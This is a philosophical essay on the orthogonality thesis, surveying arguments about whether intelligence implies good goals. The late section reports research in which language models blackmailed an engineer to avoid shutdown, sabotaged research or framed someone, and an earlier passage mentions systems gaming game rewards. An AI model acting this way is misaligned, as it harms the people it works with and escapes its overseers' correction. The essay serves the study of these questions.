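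The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. An agent that urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and a very simple agent may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* also excludes goals so complex that an agent would need five years each time it checked them. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* excludes goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. None of these exceptions depends on whether the goal is good.

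People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims.

*Possibility* is the claim that highly intelligent agents with bad or pointless goals could exist.

*Buildability* is the claim that if people can make highly intelligent machines at all, they can make ones with such goals.

*Likelihood* is the claim that the machines people actually build will probably have such goals, or at least that their intelligence is no reason to expect good goals.

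Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal, but notes that this doesn't make it easy to give a machine whatever goal one chooses. Armstrong argues that such agents could also be built. Neither claim implies that they are likely. Bicycles with square wheels are possible and easy to build, but hardly anyone makes them. The word "orthogonal" adds to the confusion because statisticians often use it for uncorrelated variables.

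Armstrong argues from the variety of human goals that intelligent agents with many different goals could be built. A digital copy of a person's brain would have whatever goals that person had. People will also work hard at almost any task at gunpoint, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. A programmer could reproduce this arrangement in one machine, with a simple part that checks progress on the task and a clever part whose overriding goal is to avoid punishment. This works only for goals whose progress a simple program can check, such as making paperclips, so it would not work for a goal like justice.

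### The same planner with a minus sign

A true value function is compatible with the possibility claim and makes it easier to state. Suppose a planner predicts the possible outcomes of each plan, calculates the plan's expected value, and picks the plan with the highest expected value. As in the earlier gambles, the clinic is worth 1, the flood wall 0.7, the library 0.4 and the fountain 0. The planner has three plans to choose from.

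| Plan | Expected v | Expected −v |
|---|---|---|
| Apply for a grant (0.8 chance of the clinic, otherwise the fountain) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Build the flood wall | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Hold a design competition (even chance of the library or the fountain) | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The planner applies for the grant if we give it v, but holds the competition, the worst of the three plans, if we give it −v. It makes the same predictions in both cases and does the same arithmetic apart from the sign. If intelligence is skill at predicting and planning, the two versions are equally intelligent, although one always picks the worst plan available.

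This argument holds even if v is complex or uncomputable. A machine that can only estimate v can negate its estimate, so the knowledge it needs to pursue the best outcomes also lets it pursue the worst. Armstrong describes a similar "anti-agent", whose only goal is to thwart someone else's goal. He compares it to a vengeful person who keeps ruining a dead enemy's country because the enemy would have hated it.

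An agent that maximises v and one that maximises −v may not be equally successful, since flooding a town takes less planning than protecting one. If v counts intelligence as good in itself, the maximiser of −v would have some reason to make itself less intelligent, though it would delay this for as long as its intelligence helped it do more harm in other ways.

Armstrong accepts that humans and neural networks may not have a separate part that scores outcomes, which would leave nowhere to put the minus sign. He starts from AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that works with any utility function but would need unlimited computing power. He then imagines asking such an agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies the possibility claim has to say that for some goals even this designer would fail, as would a whole society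 that spent a million years on the problem.

Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that pursuing a goal for its own sake doesn't have to be harder than pursuing it for pay. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we could work out how to make a lot of them without special difficulty. We would do useful research first, and we would still eat. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that simply wanted paperclips could be at least as good at making them as we would be.

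However, someone working for pay has ordinary reasons for doing a strange task. An agent without such reasons might have to avoid noticing how pointless paperclips are, and this could make it less intelligent. Yudkowsky accepts that such a loss of intelligence would refute the stronger claim, but sees no sign that it would occur. An agent that chooses plans by how many paperclips they produce does not need to consider whether paperclips have a point.

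He also argues that such an agent would not be evidence against moral truth, because it takes no position on which outcome is better. The planner that uses −v even relies on v being accurate.

### From moral truth to moral conduct

An agent that ranks outcomes correctly and then aims for the bottom of the list will strike many people as confused. They think that seeing that something is better already involves being drawn towards it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses an argument based on this idea:

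1. *Moral realism.* Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them.
2. *Knowability.* A superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any human, would know these truths.
3. *Motivational internalism.* Whoever sincerely judges an act right is necessarily moved, to some degree, to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be moved to do what is right.

This doesn't show that it *would* do what is right. A machine that was slightly moved to spare people, but far more strongly moved to make paperclips, would make paperclips. And even a machine that always did what was right would pursue the outcomes that v ranks highest only if pursuing them was right, and Foot and others deny that it is.

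Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination of assumptions needed to make a superintelligence moral the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The premises are nevertheless fairly popular. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent moral anti-realism, while 41 per cent were for internalism and 45 per cent against. If realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both views. The actual share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. The survey didn't cover moral scepticism, which would undermine the second premise, but Dung says this scepticism plays only a minor role in current debates.

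Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. But Dung argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even from the strong version. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give good ethical advice, but have no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor sincerely judges acts to be right or wrong. Perhaps the professor uses the words without fully grasping them, or means only that other people call those acts wrong. In the same way, a superintelligence could state that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

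Dung's reply seems right, because the argument works only if "knowing" the moral truths means the same thing in two premises. If it means being able to say reliably which acts are right, a superintelligence would probably have this knowledge but might not be moved by it. If it means making judgements that necessarily motivate, a superintelligence with this knowledge would be motivated by it, but intelligence doesn't guarantee having the knowledge. The planner with the minus sign, for example, sorts outcomes perfectly and is drawn to the bad ones. An internalist can say that it doesn't really understand "better", but it would still plan just as well.

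Bostrom gives a similar reply, using Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way unless they fall on a future Tuesday. This man would rather have agony next Tuesday than a slight pain on Wednesday. He might plan brilliantly, for example by booking a painful operation for a Tuesday to save the cost of an anaesthetic. Parfit thought his preferences irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be highly intelligent in the thesis's sense. Even if a *fully rational* agent would understand the moral facts and act on them, an agent might plan superbly without being fully rational.

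Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent, it might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it had nothing like our beliefs and desires.

### A realist rejoinder

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog finds these replies too hasty. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, he argues that skill at planning is part of a general ability to reason. A machine that could take over the world would have learned calculus and would know that no bachelor is married. If it can discover mathematical truths, which we don't learn by observation, it should be able to discover moral truths too. It would see that a pain on Tuesday is as bad as a pain on Wednesday, and that pleasure is worth pursuing and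 paperclips are not.

Defenders of the thesis often say that we can easily imagine a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips. Bentham's Bulldog answers that we can also imagine a being that reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which it thinks is false. We would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution.

General reasoning tends to correct errors that interfere with prediction, but it is not clear why it would correct a goal. A machine that rejected evolution would make false predictions about fossils and about which bacteria will survive a drug. A machine that didn't care about suffering could still know everything about it and make no false predictions.

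Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even a machine with a strong built-in desire for paperclips would realise, once it felt pleasure, that pleasure was more worth bringing about. People have overcome some of their evolved instincts through reflection, and he expects a machine to overcome its built-in desires in the same way. Intelligent psychopaths might seem to be a counterexample, but he replies that they do care about their own suffering, and that humans often fail to do what they have most reason to do, whereas a fully rational machine would not.

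The comparison with human instincts is of limited help. People who overcome disgust usually do so because they also care about fairness or about the people who disgust them, but a machine that wanted only paperclips would have no such second concern. The reply about psychopaths also depends on a superintelligence being fully rational, which Bostrom questions.

Bentham's Bulldog is about 85 per cent confident in moral realism and about 50 per cent confident in the orthogonality thesis. He raises the first figure to 92.5 per cent by arguing that if nothing really matters, we lose nothing by assuming that something does. That might be a good reason for people to act as if realism were true, but it doesn't make a machine any more likely to discover moral truths.

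Much of his case concerns what would happen while people designed a machine far more intelligent than any human, so it bears more on likelihood than on possibility. A commenter on the essay made a similar distinction, calling the thesis obviously true of what one could build in principle but obviously false of what is easy to build. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom the essay quotes, finds it odd that a machine would master moral philosophy in order to deceive us yet never use any of it to question its own goal. He acknowledges that this is possible but denies that it's trivial.

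### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it helps to show that AI could cause human extinction. The usual argument, as they reconstruct it, has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. The first concerns *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve any given goal.

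People can reflect on their goals, decide that some are bad and change them. Müller and Cannon therefore expect that a general superintelligence could do the same, so the thesis doesn't hold for it without further argument. A system with only instrumental intelligence might keep its goal forever. Müller and Cannon accept that such a system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, but they doubt that it would threaten human survival. Chess programs play better than any human but have no information about the world beyond the board.

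Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and would act on whatever goals it ended up with, but he doubts that it would change them. If a machine that maximises paperclips evaluated whether protecting ecosystems would be better, its only standard for "better" would be the number of paperclips. Switching goals would lead to fewer paperclips, so it wouldn't switch. Similarly, someone who is against murder would refuse a pill that made murder seem right.

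An agent may still change its goals when doing so serves the goals it already has. In Häggström's example, a powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a weaker, paperclip-maximizing machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the weaker machine complies, the powerful one will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The weaker machine agrees because that leads to more paperclips. Bostrom adds that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, or might simplify its goals because storing them takes too many resources.

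The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, rather than to maximise them. He later admitted that this is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which his opponents deny.

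The planner in the table shows that a *program* can have a fixed goal, because it has no step at which it could replace its scoring rule. Müller and Cannon could say that such a program isn't generally intelligent, however well it plans, but that wouldn't make it safe. Yudkowsky makes this point about a machine able to build Dyson spheres, vast structures that collect a star's energy. Defining "intelligent" to exclude the machine doesn't make it less powerful. A chess program can't reflect on ethics, but it is harmless because its skills are so narrow. A planner with much broader skills could understand ethics as well as anyone and use that understanding to predict what people will do.

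Müller and Cannon's stronger point is that humans, the only general intelligence we know of, do revise their goals. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that some people starve themselves for a political cause. Dung's other suggestion, that people and machines may differ in this respect, is more plausible. Häggström thinks people change their goals partly because they don't know what they want. A machine with many vague and conflicting goals might change them for similar reasons, so how often it does so may depend on how people build it.

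Even if machines revise their goals, they need not all arrive at the same ones. Armstrong points out that for every superintelligence to end up with the same few goals, this would have to happen even when its designers knew about the danger and did everything they could to prevent it. He finds that very unlikely, though he thinks it more plausible that there are a few particular goals no superintelligence could have. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, considers an intermediate possibility in which goals drift towards one of several stable sets. Designers would then have to find out which initial goals lead to good final ones.

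A machine that did pursue v would not necessarily be good for us either. If hedonism is true, the machine might act like the pleasure-maximising genie and leave no room for humans. Häggström recalls that Bostrom suggested a compromise: set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals, and use the remaining galaxies to produce pleasure. If v was simply total pleasure, a machine that strictly maximised v would refuse this compromise.

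### Does learning bring values with it?

Some philosophers and scientists think that becoming intelligent tends to produce good values, even if bad ones remain possible. Dung discusses a 2020 argument by Peter Railton that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. Railton points to psychopaths, whose lack of moral feeling seems to go with other cognitive deficits. If the two abilities have a common root, developers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems.

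Dung replies that a superintelligence could be the best in the world at answering moral questions and still not care about the answers. This defends the possibility claim, which Railton doesn't deny. The likelihood claim depends on what "responding" to suffering involves. A nurse and a torturer both have to notice pain, and both may be very good at it. If a machine learns only to notice pain, Railton's argument gives no reason to expect it to behave well. If machines learn from people who treat pain as a reason to help, they might also learn to help, but that would be due to their teachers as much as to intelligence.

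Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it the most reward. Developers can train sophisticated systems this way to pursue very simple rewards, such as a video game score. Some have found ways to collect points without playing the game as intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether developers could also produce very broad abilities with almost any reward, and whether systems trained in other ways have goals at all. If only some rewards can produce broad abilities, we could infer something about a superintelligence's goals from its abilities.

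In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) goes further than Railton and argues that the thesis does not apply to language models. In his account, animals evolved knowledge and values together. A bitter taste both predicts that a berry is poisonous and makes the animal spit it out. An animal therefore uses its values to pick out which parts of the world deserve attention. Without values, an agent would face the frame problem of having far too many possible courses of events to examine. A chess game with about 30 moves available at each of about 60 turns has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

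Language models continue a text in ways that resemble what people have written, rather than searching for the outcome that a value function ranks highest. Heylighen thinks they absorb human values from this writing, because most published writing condemns murder and theft. He puts the probability at zero that such a model would suggest using human flesh if someone asked it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible.

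Heylighen is right that an intelligent agent needs to know what is relevant, but relevance depends on the agent's goal. Chess programs face the same enormous number of sequences of moves, and they beat every human player by concentrating on the moves most likely to help win the game. An agent that maximised paperclips would need to know about steel prices and about anyone likely to switch it off. An agent that maximised −v would need much the same information as one that maximised v, since both would need to know what makes people's lives go well or badly.

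His other argument is that no strict utility function for the real world could be computed in full. This counts equally against a perfect maximiser of v and a perfect maximiser of paperclips, but it doesn't rule out an agent that pursues either goal by shortcuts, as people pursue theirs.

The claim about language models is more specific and more plausible. A machine trained mostly on human writing will probably learn a great deal about human values, and its behaviour will often reflect them. This is a reason to doubt that its goals will be picked at random from all possible goals. But human writing also includes stories about blackmailers, tyrants and murderous robots, and a model can continue those too.

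### How trained models behave

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's models did this and how to stop it. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations in which the model could not use software tools. In a situation its training didn't cover, the model apparently treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

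Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They measured how often each version misbehaved in three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
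| Examples of an AI advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | about zero |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude | 19% |

The training examples of advice worked best, although they looked least like the tests. In those examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, whereas in the tests the model itself had to act. What the model learned about advising others carried over to its own conduct. In another experiment, a model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent after it was trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well.

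Other training carried over much less. Examples that closely resembled the tests improved results on those tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Anthropic had used such examples for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from the tests. Kutasov and colleagues consider training so close to the tests risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

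These results count against the view that language models are ethical by default. Heylighen gives blackmail as an example of an obvious wrong that developers can train models to avoid, and the experiments suggest he is right. But some of the models resorted to blackmail until they had further training, even though they had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing that condemns it.

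The results also give some support to the claim that intelligence and conduct can vary independently. Every version in the table started from the same model, and the training aimed to change its behaviour rather than improve its reasoning, yet the rate of misbehaviour ranged from 22 per cent to about zero. This shows that, at the level of intelligence these models have reached, what developers choose to teach makes a large difference to how well a model behaves, but it doesn't show that a far more intelligent machine could have *any* goal.

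The results also do not show that training with the opposite aim would be harder. The advice taught the model why some actions were better than others, and a developer with bad intentions could presumably write advice that taught the reverse. The success of good training is therefore evidence that developers can influence a model's values, as expected if the buildability claim is true. It is also a reason to hope that harmful models are unlikely, since few developers want a model that blackmails people.

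### What people infer from intelligence

Many people expect a more intelligent machine to be a more moral one. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett tested this in nine experiments with 3,895 participants. In several, British participants read that experts had assessed either a fictional machine called OmegaAI or a man called Tom as having very high or very low intelligence. Those who read about high intelligence rated the machine or the man as more moral.

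Myers and Everett found that participants expected a more intelligent agent to have better motives as well as greater moral competence. To check whether participants only expected an intelligent machine to understand morality, which would be reasonable, they asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harming them. They told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were.

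In the last experiment, 365 people read that a breakthrough had made either Tom or a machine called OmegaAI vastly more intelligent, and rated on a scale from −50 to 50 how much this would change other traits. On average, they expected OmegaAI's moral competence to rise by 1.25 times the standard deviation of the answers, and its moral motivation by 0.92 times. The results for Tom were almost the same. People also expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

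These experiments measure what people believe, and Myers and Everett accept that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks. The participants had no evidence about OmegaAI's motives, so their answers reflect an assumption about how intelligence and morality go together. They gave these answers even when the researchers had defined "intelligent" without any moral sense, much as Bostrom does for his thesis. This suggests that the answers don't depend on a moral sense in the ordinary word.

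The assumption may give roughly the right answer about today's AI systems. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral judgements, but attribute this largely to developers' work on safety training. Someone who trusts a model because it is intelligent would have just as much reason to trust an equally intelligent model that had no safety training.
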